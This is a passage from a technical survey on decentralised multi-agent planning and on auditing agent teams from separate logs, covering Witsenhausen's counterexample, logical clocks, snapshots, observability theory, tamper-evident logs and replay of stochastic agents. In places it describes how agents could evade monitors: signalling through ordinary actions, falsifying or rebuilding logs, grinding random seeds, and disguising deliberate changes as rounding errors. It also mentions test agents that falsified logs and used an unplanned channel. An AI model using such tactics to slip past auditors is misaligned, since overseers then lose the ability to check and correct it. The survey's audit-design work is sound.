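The sharing protocol also limits what the developer can check later. If robots share both observations and actions after a delay, the developer can compare every action with its prescription, though perhaps too late to intervene. If they share only actions, the developer can detect an action that the prescription never allows, but not one that it allows only for a different observation. A robot that set off although its aisle was blocked would look the same as one that had found its aisle clear. The developer's belief would then be wrong, because the Bayes' rule update assumes the robot followed its prescription.

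### Actions that carry information

Teammates can also learn something from an agent's action. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem that shows how much this matters. Engineers knew that the best rule for a single controller is linear if the system is linear, the random disturbances follow a bell curve and the costs are quadratic. A linear rule multiplies the observation by a fixed number. Witsenhausen showed that the best rule for a team of two may not be linear, even under the same conditions.

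The team wants to bring a number, X₀, to zero. The number starts out random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees it exactly and adds U₁, which produces X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller sees X₁ with random noise of standard deviation 1, and subtracts U₂. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, the team's expected cost is

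J = k² E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²]

The first term penalizes the first controller's effort, with k = 0.2 in the standard version, and the second penalizes the error that remains at the end. The first controller has perfect information, while the second has only a noisy observation but can act without a penalty on its effort.

In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) work through the problem with its standard parameter values. If the first controller does nothing, the cost is 0.9615. The best linear rules reduce it only to 0.96. Under these rules, the first controller moves the number either about 4 per cent or about 96 per cent of the way to zero.

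A cruder rule does much better. The first controller moves every positive number to +4 and every negative number to −4. If X₀ is 6, for example, it subtracts 2, at a cost of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. The second controller might then read 4.7. Since the true value must be +4 or −4, it subtracts 4, leaving zero. It makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds four standard deviations. Zhu and Başar show that this rule costs less than 0.3742, and that adjusting the two target points and the second controller's response lowers the cost to about 0.3648.

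If the first controller could send X₀ to the second, the cost would be zero. That is 0.96 lower than the cost under the best linear rules, but at most about 0.365 lower than the lowest cost achievable without the message, because the first controller's action can already convey much of the same information. A developer who considers only simple plans can therefore overestimate how much a team needs a communication channel.

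Nobody has found an exact formula for the best rule in the standard version. In a preprint, Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when a linear rule is best. If the starting number's standard deviation is no more than half that of the noise, a linear rule is best however heavily effort is penalized; otherwise, it is best only if k is high enough. For the standard version, where k is 0.2, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98. They also claim that below the threshold, no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces can be exactly optimal, which would rule out the two-point rule. In numerical searches at 192 settings, they found 39 improvements on the best linear rule, all below the threshold.

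Longer chains can also make the best plan sensitive to small errors in the model. Zhu and Başar added a third controller and required the first two to use linear rules. In the best plan they found, the middle controller does a substantial share of the work when the variance of the starting number is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Just above that range, the plan changes abruptly, and the first two controllers do almost nothing.

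An auditor could miss that U₁ = −2 is a message, because it looks like an ordinary correction in the first controller's log and no record of messages would include it. Agents may still be able to communicate after a developer removes their radio. The OpenAI test agents discussed later used a channel that their designers had not planned.

### Communication at random times

Radio contact is often intermittent and can depend on where an agent travels. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models teams in this situation as a semi-decentralised POMDP. At each step, the agents in contact put their whole histories on a common blackboard and follow a joint plan based on it, while the others follow their own policies.

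In Al-Husseini and colleagues' model, the chance of contact can depend on the state of the world and on what the agents do, so a plan may send a robot somewhere because the radio works there. In Goldman and Zilberstein's earlier model, an agent can broadcast at any step but incurs a penalty for doing so. Al-Husseini and colleagues assume that shared data arrives instantly and without errors, and that the planner knows the contact probabilities in advance. Their problem is NEXP-complete, like the ordinary Dec-POMDP.

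The RS-SDA* solver builds plans one decision at a time. It gives each unfinished plan a score that is never lower than the best result the plan could lead to, and always extends the plan with the highest score. When the highest-scoring plan is a finished one, no other plan can beat it, so the search can stop. To save work, the solver merges histories that have the same consequences for the rest of the task.

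Al-Husseini and colleagues compared teams that never share, teams that share when they have contact, and teams that always share:

| Test problem | When the agents have contact | Steps | Never | With contact | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 75 per cent chance if both listen | 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| Firefighting | Both fight the fire at the same house | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
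| Box pushing | Both are in a marked area | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers, radio at survey sites | Both are at or beside the same unsurveyed site | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, radio at drill sites | Both are at or beside the same undrilled site | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | One has arrived and the other is one cell away | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

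The two Mars rows involve the same rovers and task. Over six steps, radio contact at the survey sites adds nothing, while contact at the drill sites adds almost as much as constant contact. Drilling takes both rovers and surveying takes one, so the rovers probably have to meet at the drill sites anyway. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must collect a patient together and deliver the patient to a hospital. Brief contact near each meeting point achieves 96 per cent of the score with constant contact.

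The tiger result needs more caution. The paper's appendix gives the agents' hearing accuracy as 0.75, but the score for constant sharing matches the usual accuracy of 0.85. With an accuracy of 0.85 and a 75 per cent chance of sharing, the two-step plan described earlier would average −2 + 0.75 × 12.815 − 0.25 × 2 = 7.11 points. Repeating it four times would average 28.4 points over eight steps, more than the supposed optimum of 27.2. Either the test didn't use the appendix's settings, or the solver missed a better plan.

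All the test problems are small, with at most 512 states and ten steps. In these problems, a radio link can add anywhere from no value to nearly as much as constant contact would, but the results don't show how much a link typically adds in real fleets.

### Choosing before the data is shared

Agents that replan while running may also work out different joint actions if they have seen different things, and each will then carry out its part of a different plan. For example, two robots could each expect the other to give way. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) proposes a way for two agents to reduce this risk without sharing all their data. The method aims to have both agents choose the same joint action, which the paper calls action consistency, and to have that action be the one that would look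 best with all the data.

Agent 1 lists everything that agent 2 might have seen but not shared. For each possibility, it works out which joint action would be best if both agents' data were combined. For each joint action, it then adds up the probabilities of the cases where that action is best. If the highest total is above a threshold, 1 − ε, agent 1 chooses that action. Otherwise, it asks to communicate.

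Agent 1 then repeats the reasoning from agent 2's side, for each observation agent 2 might have made, to find the probability that agent 2 will choose the same joint action. Finally, it estimates how much the missing data would change that action's expected result. If the change is too large, the agents share data even though they may already agree on what to do.

The method guarantees that both agents make the best choice only if both calculated probabilities equal 1. Otherwise it gives a probability of success. Shimron and Indelman calculate this by multiplying the chance that the action is best by the chance that the teammate chooses it. This is correct if the two events are independent, but both depend on what agent 2 has seen. If each has a probability of 0.7, the formula gives 0.49, but the chance that both happen could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

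Shimron and Indelman tested the method on simulated robots that search a grid for fires with sensors that are right 75 per cent of the time. In the smaller test, each robot has privately observed that the cell to the right is empty. Each would check that cell again if it relied only on its own evidence. But the cell below is more uncertain than the cell to the right once both readings are combined, so both robots should go down. With the method, each robot considers what the other may have seen, and both choose to go down without communicating.

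A larger test used a four-by-four grid, with two unshared readings per robot and four rounds of planning:

| Method | Inconsistent choices | Rounds with communication | Score using all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| Never share | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| New method, shares reluctantly | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| New method, shares readily | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

The new method halved the number of inconsistent choices, but one in four choices was still inconsistent. This may be partly because ε was 0.8, which let a robot choose a joint action without communicating if that action had just over a 20 per cent chance of being best. The differences in score are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.4 to 0.5 points across the 75 runs, so the test is better evidence about consistency than about performance.

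The method assumes that the channel is instant, error-free and available whenever an agent asks for it. In the tests, the robots also know each other's positions and actions. The calculation requires much more computation if the robots go a long time without sharing. With ten unshared yes-or-no readings each, every robot has 1,024 possible sets of readings, which makes more than a million combinations across the team.

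In all of these models, when agents share data, each knows that the other has received it. Real channels can lose a message without the sender noticing. Suppose the two tiger agents send each other reports, but agent 2's report is lost. Agent 2 knows both sounds and assumes that agent 1 does too, but agent 1 knows only its own sound and listens again. When the sounds agree, agent 2 opens a door alone. The second step is then worth 0.7225 × 9 − 0.0225 × 101 − 0.255 × 2 = 3.7 points, instead of 12.8. Agent 1 could confirm each report it receives, but the confirmation could also be lost. An auditor would need both logs to discover the loss, because agent 2's log would show that it sent the report and agent 1's would have no record of it.

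## What theory says about auditing from separate logs

An auditor cannot detect a lost report, or many other faults, from any single log. How much the auditor learns by comparing several logs depends on what the agents recorded and whether the auditor can line up their entries.

### Two logs that look like coin tosses

Suppose the two tiger agents each listen once per episode and write down "left" or "right", and the tiger is placed at random in each new episode. Each agent hears the tiger on the left half the time, whether its hearing accuracy is 0.85, 0.75, or no better than guessing. One agent's log therefore looks like a record of fair coin tosses, and even with a longer log, an auditor could not tell how well the agent's microphone works.

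The two logs agree whenever both agents hear correctly or both hear wrongly. This happens in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of episodes at an accuracy of 0.85, and in 62.5 per cent at 0.75. When the agents listened twice per episode, an auditor could compare one agent's two sounds, but here the auditor can only compare one agent's log with the other's.

Suppose the auditor wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time when both accuracies are 0.85, and to notice 90 per cent of the time when both have fallen to 0.75. The usual formula for the number of episodes is

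n = [(1.645 × √(0.745 × 0.255) + 1.282 × √(0.625 × 0.375)) ÷ (0.745 − 0.625)]² ≈ 124

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The formula gives about 125 episodes, which is a slight underestimate because agreements come in whole numbers. With 133 episodes and an alarm at 90 or fewer agreements, the auditor meets both targets.

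The auditor must compare entries from the same episode. Sounds from different episodes agree half the time, however accurate the microphones are, because the tiger's positions are unrelated. Suppose agent 2's log lost one entry halfway through, and the auditor pairs the logs line by line. The paired entries agree 74.5 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, for an average of about 62 per cent. Worn microphones produce almost exactly the same rate, but both microphones here are fine. An episode number in every entry would prevent this mistake.

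Even with perfect matching, the agreement rate doesn't identify the faulty agent. If the agents have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make independent errors, their agreement rate A satisfies

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

An agreement rate of 62.5 per cent fits two agents with accuracies of 0.75 each, but also one healthy agent at 0.85 and another at about 0.68. A third agent's log would determine all three accuracies, as long as every agent is right more often than not, because the three pairs of logs give three equations in three unknowns.

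### Which event came first

Tiger episodes are easy to number, but robots that work continuously may share no step count, and their clocks can disagree. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) shows how to order events without relying on real clocks. One event happened before another if the same process did both in that order, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

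In Lamport's logical clocks, each agent keeps a counter, raises it between events, and attaches its current value to every message. If the receiver's counter is not already above that value, the receiver raises it above. For example, if robot 1 sends a message at 7 and robot 2's counter is at 3, robot 2 raises it to 8. An event that happened before another therefore always has the lower number.

A lower clock value does not prove that an event happened first. If robot 1 entered a junction at clock value 7 and robot 2 entered it at 9, and no chain of messages connects the two events, either robot may have been first. Lamport still sorts all events into a single list, breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the processes. This helps a running system because every agent can work out the same list and use it to decide, for example, who gets a shared tool next. But an auditor who builds a trace this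 way should not treat it as the order in which events happened, because a different set of valid clocks could give a different list. To find out which pairs of events have a definite order, the auditor needs each message to carry an identifier that both the sender and the receiver log.

Real clocks can order some of the remaining pairs. If the robots' clocks never differ by more than 50 milliseconds, entries stamped 200 milliseconds apart happened in the order their timestamps show, but entries stamped 30 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order.

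An auditor who calls two events concurrent also assumes that the logs include every message. Witsenhausen's problem showed that an ordinary action can carry information. If robot 1 leaves a crate in robot 2's path and robot 2 turns back, robot 1's action caused robot 2's, but a log of radio messages would not connect them.

### States the team may have been in

Suppose a rule forbids two robots from being in a junction at the same time. Robot 1 enters the junction, leaves it and parks. Robot 2 picks up a box, enters the junction and leaves it. Each robot logs its three events in order.

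At any moment, each robot has completed zero to three of its events, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combined states. Without messages or reliable clocks, the auditor cannot rule out any of them. In one of them, robot 1 has completed one event and robot 2 has completed two, so both are in the junction.

Now suppose robot 1 sends the message "clear" as it leaves, and robot 2 enters the junction on receiving it. Robot 2's second event can no longer come before robot 1's second event. That leaves 12 states:

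| Events completed by robot 1 | Robot 2: none | Robot 2: one | Robot 2: two | Robot 2: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| One | Possible | Possible | Impossible (both in the junction) | Impossible |
| Two | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Three | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The 12 remaining states are consistent, meaning that none includes the receipt of a message without its sending. The message also reduces the number of possible orders of the six events from 20 to 10.

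A property is possibly true if at least one order that fits the logs passes through a state where the property holds. It is definitely true if every order that fits the logs does. Without the message, the robots were possibly in the junction together, but not definitely, because robot 1 might have left before robot 2 arrived. With the message, the auditor can rule out a meeting, and the junction was definitely empty at some point between robot 1's exit and robot 2's entry. An auditor who finds only that a violation possibly happened still doesn't know whether it did.

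Checking these properties can take a very long time. With n agents and k events each, there can be as many as (k + 1)ⁿ combined states. For ten agents with 20 events each, that is about 17 trillion.

For some properties, all known search methods take exponential time in the worst case. Suppose each agent logs one event, which switches its own variable from false to true, and no agent sends a message. Every combination of true and false is then a state the team may have been in. To decide whether a logical formula about these variables could have been true, the auditor must decide whether some combination makes it true. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

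The junction rule is much easier to check, because each robot's log shows when that robot was inside. The auditor starts with the first visit in each log. If one visit certainly ended before the other began, the auditor discards the earlier visit and moves to that robot's next one. The search stops when the two visits could have overlapped or when a log runs out. The auditor discards each visit at most once, so even long logs take little time. The same method works for any number of agents if the property requires each agent to meet its own condition at the same moment. Developers can make safety rules easier to audit by writing them in this form.

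### Taking a snapshot of a running team

Because a monitor cannot wait for complete logs, it has to ask the agents for their current states, which they will not all record at the same instant. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates the problem with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. The record contains two tokens if an observer records the sender just before it sends the token and the channel just after, and none if the observer records the channel before the send and the sender after it.

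Their solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. One process records its own state and sends a marker along every outgoing channel before sending anything else.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends out markers of its own.
3. When a later marker arrives on another channel, the process records the messages that came through that channel after it recorded its own state.

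The method assumes that channels lose no messages and deliver them in the order sent. Even then, the team may never have been in the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport prove only that the team could have gone from its state when the snapshot began to the recorded state, and from there to its state when the snapshot ended.

Such a snapshot is enough to detect a stable property, which remains true once it becomes true. An example is deadlock, in which two robots each wait for the other to move. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the robots are deadlocked by the time it is finished. If it contains none, there was none when the snapshot began, though one may have formed since. Being in a junction together is not a stable property, so a snapshot could miss a real meeting or include one that didn't happen.

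### Predicting whether the logs will be enough

Before a team of agents starts, its developer would like to know whether the logs will always be enough to tell a good run from a bad one. Tripakis (2004) studied this question in *Distributed Observation Problems*, using a finite model of all the event sequences a system can produce. Each observer records the events it can see, in order, and sends its log to a central decision point after the run. The system is jointly observable if no good run leaves exactly the same logs as a bad run.

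Suppose robot 1 must unlock a gate before robot 2 drives through, but the gate is broken and robot 2 can go first. Robot 1 logs "unlocked" and robot 2 logs "drove through" whichever goes first, so the system is not jointly observable.

This case is easy to spot, but Tripakis proved that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model with two or more observers. His original proof used a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. In a warehouse version, robot 1 logs the type of each job, robot 2 logs the lamps that flash, and every job in a run is either good or bad:

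| Job | Lamps in a good run | Lamps in a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Red, green | Red |
| Type 2 | Blue | Green, blue |

A single job of either type leaves different logs in good and bad runs. But if the robots do a type 1 job and then a type 2 job, the lamps flash red, green, blue in both good and bad runs. Robot 2's log does not record where one job ended and the next began, so the auditor cannot tell the runs apart. With a longer table of jobs, the shortest ambiguous sequence might be very long or might not exist, and no algorithm can determine for every table whether such a sequence exists.

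The theorem concerns predictions about all possible runs, so an auditor can still judge a finished one. Given the model and the actual logs, a program can check whether any good run fits the logs and whether any bad run does. If both do, the auditor cannot tell from the logs whether the run was good or bad.

Prediction is also possible if events in different logs can always happen in any order relative to each other. Tripakis proves that such a system is jointly observable exactly when two conditions hold: a single observer who saw every logged event in order could tell good runs from bad ones, and the rule does not depend on the order of events that no one observer sees together. An algorithm can check both conditions. The rule "no robot may report more than three faults" meets the second condition, but "unlock the gate before anyone drives through" does not.

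The observers must also send enough information. In *Decentralized Observation Problems*, Tripakis gives an example with six possible runs. An auditor with the full logs can always tell whether the run was good, but an auditor with a single yes-or-no report from each observer cannot always tell, however the reports are combined. Dashboards that show each robot as "OK" or "not OK" could have the same weakness.

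### When one observer can tell

Some systems can be audited without comparing logs, because the evidence of a fault always reaches one agent. In *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, Tripakis and Rudie call their version of this condition "at least one can tell", which requires that in every run at least one observer can determine from its own log whether the run was good.

In one of their examples, recast here with parcels, robot 1 scans a parcel, robot 2 loads it, and they repeat this until the work is done. In a bad run, robot 2 then loads extra parcels that nobody scanned. An auditor with both logs can always detect a bad run by counting scans and loads, but neither robot can always detect one from its own log. After one scan and two loads, for example, robot 1's log fits a good run with one parcel, and robot 2's fits a good run with two.

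An algorithm can check this condition for any finite model. Tripakis and Rudie bound its running time by a multiple of pⁿ⁺² × mⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of observers, p is the number of states in the model of all runs, and m is the number of states in the model of good runs. With ten states in each model, the formula gives 10⁷ for two observers and 10¹³ for five.

Co-diagnosability is a similar condition for faults. Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis extended fault diagnosis from one observer to several in 2000. *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Qiu and Kumar, 2006) defines a system as co-diagnosable if, whenever a failure occurs, at least one local observer detects it within a bounded delay without communicating with the others. The paper gives algorithms that check this in time polynomial in the size of the models.

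Co-diagnosability is easier to check than joint observability, but not because it permits a delay. Sengupta and Tripakis (2002), in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*, proved that decentralized diagnosability can remain undecidable even when observers have a bounded number of steps to diagnose a fault. Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, show why by turning an observation problem into a diagnosis problem. They add an invisible fault event to the end of each run that the observers should flag, and allow no delay.

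The two results rest on different assumptions about how observers combine their information. Co-diagnosability requires one observer to be certain from its own log, while joint observability allows the auditor to apply any rule to all the logs together.

A counterexample to co-diagnosability consists of a faulty run and, for each observer, a fault-free run that leaves that observer with the same log. The fault-free run can be different for each observer, so a program can compare them with the faulty run using a fixed amount of memory. A counterexample to joint observability needs one good run that matches a bad run in every log. In the lamp example, the lamps in one run can get further and further ahead of those in the other while the jobs still match, so there is no fixed limit on how much the program must store.

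| Question about the model | How observers may combine their logs | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the logs always show whether a run was good? | In any way | No, with two or more observers |
| Do they, if events in different logs can occur in any order? | In any way | Yes |
| Can one observer always tell whether a run was good? | Not at all | Yes, in polynomial time for a fixed number of observers |
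| Does one observer detect every fault within a bounded delay? | Not at all | Yes, in polynomial time |

A developer can sometimes make a system pass the easier tests by adding a sensor. If robot 2 also recorded each scan, it could detect the extra parcels by itself. Otherwise, the developer has to collect both logs.

In these models, a run is either possible or impossible, with no probability attached. By that standard, worn microphones are never observable, because any pattern of agreement between the tiger agents could occur at either accuracy. A statistical test can still detect the wear with known error rates. A system that fails an observability test may therefore be worth auditing if the auditor can accept some mistakes.

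### Logs that an agent may have altered

An agent that breaks a rule may also falsify its log, as OpenAI's test agents did in a case discussed later. Hash chains, which Nian and colleagues include in their levels of protection, make this harder. Each entry eₖ gets a code hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ). The hash function H turns data into a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. However, an agent that controls its own log could rebuild the whole chain after a change, or keep two chains and show them to different auditors.

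Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, deal with this by having other machines keep evidence. Their system works as follows:

1. Each machine, or node, logs every message it sends or receives in a hash chain.
2. It attaches a signed copy of its latest code to each message, and the receiver returns a signed acknowledgement with a code of its own.
3. Other nodes, called witnesses, collect these signed codes and regularly inspect the node's log. If two codes signed by the same node don't fit on one chain, they prove that it tampered with its log.
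4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs to a reference copy of the node's program and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

If the tiger agents used this system, agent 1 could not receive a report and later delete it unnoticed, because agent 2 would hold the signed acknowledgement. A missing acknowledgement would prove much less, because agent 1 may have refused to answer or a message may have been lost.

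PeerReview guarantees that it will eventually detect any fault that affects a correct node and produce irrefutable evidence against a faulty node. It also guarantees that a correct node can always defend itself against a false accusation. Both guarantees depend on messages eventually arriving and on each node having at least one honest witness. Haeberlen and colleagues assign witnesses by consistent hashing, a fixed formula that prevents nodes from choosing friendly ones. They tested the system on a network file system, a peer-to-peer system and an overlay multicast system, but not on agents that interpret sensor data. In *FullReview*, Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) object that PeerReview does not cope with selfish nodes, which try to save their own resources.

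Replay can detect when a robot departs from its program, but it can't detect errors in the program itself. If a developer gives every robot the same bad policy, the reference copy makes the same bad choices and every robot passes. Replay also assumes that the logged inputs are accurate. If robot 1 records a clear aisle as blocked and stays away from the crate, its action matches its log. The auditor could discover the false entry only from other evidence, such as the log of a robot that drove down the same aisle at the same time.

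### Replaying agents that act at random

Witnesses can rely on exact comparison of outputs only if the same inputs always produce the same output, which is not true of most language models. If an honest agent's policy takes an unusual action 1 per cent of the time, a witness that treated this action as proof of a fault would wrongly accuse the agent about ten times in 1,000 decisions, and the agent could no longer be sure of clearing itself.

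Faults can also be hard to detect when an agent is supposed to act at random. If an agent should choose between two routes with equal probability but always goes left, each left turn is still a permitted move. A correct agent would go left ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so a long log would expose the fault. As with the tiger agents, the auditor would be relying on statistics.

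The developer can make an agent's random choices repeatable by logging the random numbers along with the inputs. The agent must not choose these numbers freely, because it could try one after another until the policy produced the action it wanted. The numbers could come from another machine, or the agent could commit to them in its hash chain before it sees the input.

For a language model, the witness also needs the same version of the model and all the text the agent received, including tool results. Even then, the replay may not match the original, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change a word, after which the rest of the output may diverge. If witnesses allow for small differences, an agent may be able to pass off a deliberate change as a rounding error. Replay also takes longer than the brief checks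 that Nian and colleagues timed, because the witness has to run the model again.

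## Simulation experiments with computed and learned team policies

Researchers get team policies for simulation experiments either from a planner, which computes them from a model, or from a learning program, which improves them by trial and error.

### How far exact planning gets

One family of exact planners uses multi-agent A*, which searches through unfinished joint policies much like the semi-decentralised solver described earlier. An unfinished policy's score is the reward expected from the actions chosen so far plus an estimate of the remaining reward. The estimate is never too low, so the planner can discard a policy whose score is below the value of a finished policy.

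Suppose the Dec-Tiger team has three steps and both agents open the left door at the first, which loses them 15 points on average. For the other two steps, the planner can assume that the agents will share every sound, which would earn them 10.8 points and bring the estimated total to −4.2. The cautious plan described earlier is worth 5.19, so the planner can discard all 531,441 plans that begin with both agents opening the left door. If the planner used a cruder estimate, assuming that the agents could see the tiger and earn 20 points at each of those two steps, the total would be 25 and it would have to keep searching among those plans.

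The original search chose all the actions for a step at once. At the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, this gives every unfinished policy the 43 million extensions calculated earlier. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) has the planner choose one action for one history of one agent at a time, so every unfinished policy has only three extensions. The number of complete policies is the same, but the planner can abandon a bad one sooner. Koops (2025) built three solvers on this kind of search, for exact and approximate planning.

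Exact planning still works only for short runs. The exact scores given earlier for teams that never share information covered eight steps of Dec-Tiger and four of box pushing. To plan further ahead, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, gave up the guarantee of finding the best plan. Each agent acts only on its last few observations. Over 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, a plan for an agent that uses its last three sounds must specify 783 actions, compared with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for an agent that uses every sound it has heard.

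A second search computes an upper limit on the score of any plan by assuming that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. On box pushing with up to 100 steps, the plans scored within 1 per cent of this limit. Koops and colleagues say that their methods handle horizons more than ten times as long as exact planners can.

### Planning with very little memory

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, restrict memory further, giving each agent a fixed number of memory states, sometimes only two. At each step, an agent uses its current observation and memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. Planning time grows polynomially with model size.

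Their method, RS-CPI, improves one agent's policy at a time, like Nair and colleagues' older method, which could get stuck in the crate problem. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two agents each pick A or B:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −10 | 6 |

Suppose each agent starts by picking A 90 per cent of the time. Agent 1's expected score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points from A and −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = −8.4 points from B, so it settles on A. Agent 2 does the same, and the team stays at 2 points.

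RS-CPI avoids this by being risk-seeking at first. It replaces each reward r with e^(λr) before averaging, which gives high rewards extra weight. With λ = 1, A scores about 6.7 and B about 40.3. Agent 1 picks B, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The method then lowers λ to zero, so it ends by maximising the ordinary average. It also blends each new policy with the old one, so the agents keep trying other actions for longer.

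Even so, RS-CPI guarantees only a local optimum. Once it converges, no agent can raise the team's score by changing its rule at one step while everything else stays the same.

Sinha and colleagues compared RS-CPI with the sliding-window planner from 2024 and with FB-HSVI, an older planner that aims to come within a chosen distance of the best score. The last column of this table gives a simple benchmark for Dec-Tiger. The benchmark repeats the best three-step plan and adds one or two four-step plans when the total number of steps is not a multiple of three. Aras and Dutech give the value of the best four-step plan as 4.80.

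| Steps | FB-HSVI | Sliding-window planner | RS-CPI, two memory states | Repeated short plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 | 15.18 |
| 20 | 28.75 | 29.12 | 27.63 | 30.36 |
| 50 | 80.66 | 81.03 | 54.11 | 82.26 |
| 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 | 170.88 |

The values of the short plans add up because, when the agents start again, they ignore earlier sounds and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. At 20 and 50 steps, the repeated plans beat all three planners, so none of the planners found the best plan. With three memory states, RS-CPI reached 31.58 at 20 steps.

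RS-CPI's result at 100 steps shows that a local optimum can be poor. An agent needs only two memory states to repeat the three-step plan, because it only has to remember the first sound until it hears the second. Thirty-three repetitions followed by one more listen would score 169.3 points, about 49 more than RS-CPI achieved. When Sinha and colleagues removed the blending of old and new policies, the team scored −200, the same as listening at every step.

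Larger problems do not always need more memory. Agents with a single memory state can use only the step number and their current observation, yet over 100 steps of the Mars rovers problem they scored 252.6, beating FB-HSVI (249.9) and the sliding-window planner (234.1). On Dec-Tiger, which has far fewer states, such agents scored −123. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the other planners are faster, but point out that those planners rely on windows of only three or four observations.

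### Learning together and acting apart

Planners need a model of the world. A developer who has only a simulator, or whose problem is too large for a planner, can use centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). One common version works as follows:

1. Each agent has a neural network that turns its local history into a probability for each action. The agents act in the simulator using only these networks.
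2. The training program records the true state, all the observations and actions, and the team's reward.
3. Another network, the critic, uses everyone's information to estimate how much reward the team should expect.
4. If the team does better than this estimate, the program makes the actions that the agents took more likely. If it does worse, the program makes them less likely.
5. After many rounds, the developer discards the critic and loads each agent's own network into that agent.

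Other versions replace the critic with a mixing network. Each agent's network scores that agent's possible actions, and the mixing network combines these scores into one for the joint action. At run time, each agent picks the action with its own highest score. This is safe only if the agents' separate choices make up the best joint action. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, write the condition as

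argmaxₐ Q(τ, a) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ))

Here τᵢ is agent i's local history, Qᵢ is the score of its action aᵢ, and Q is the score of the joint action. "Argmax" means the action with the highest score. Value decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy the condition by adding the agents' scores. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's score never lowers the team's score.

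The condition ensures that the agents pick the joint action with the highest score, but the score may be wrong. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small game. Two agents earn 11 points if both pick their first action, but lose 30 if one picks its first action and the other its second. The best VDN team gave the 11-point pair of actions a score of −8.95 and chose a pair worth 6. VDN adds up a separate score for each agent's action, so it cannot represent an action that is excellent with one partner action and terrible with another.

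Training can also teach agents to guess what their teammates will do. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds networks that estimate each teammate's observations and next action. The training program corrects the predicted actions against the real ones, but at run time each agent has only its own observations. An agent may therefore act on a wrong guess about a teammate, and an auditor would have to rerun the agent's networks to find out what it had guessed.

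### What 37 trained teams relied on

Agents can score highly without learning to cope with separate information if the task does not require it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined this in 37 scenarios from seven widely used sets of test problems. They trained teams with a shared critic (MAPPO) and with a separate critic for each agent (IPPO). Under each method, they compared recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, with memoryless ones, training each kind of team ten times.

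Their first measure is the memory gap, the average score of the recurrent team minus that of the memoryless team. The others use mutual information. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

is the amount of uncertainty that knowing Y removes. The vertical bar means "given". A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In the formulas below, Aᵢ is agent i's action, Oᵢ is its current observation and τᵢ is its past. The program represents the past by the network's memory or by a window of recent steps.

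- Observation use is I(Oᵢ; Aᵢ) ÷ H(Aᵢ), the share of an agent's behaviour that its current observation predicts.
- History use is I(τᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ) ÷ H(Aᵢ | Oᵢ), the share of the remaining uncertainty that its past removes.
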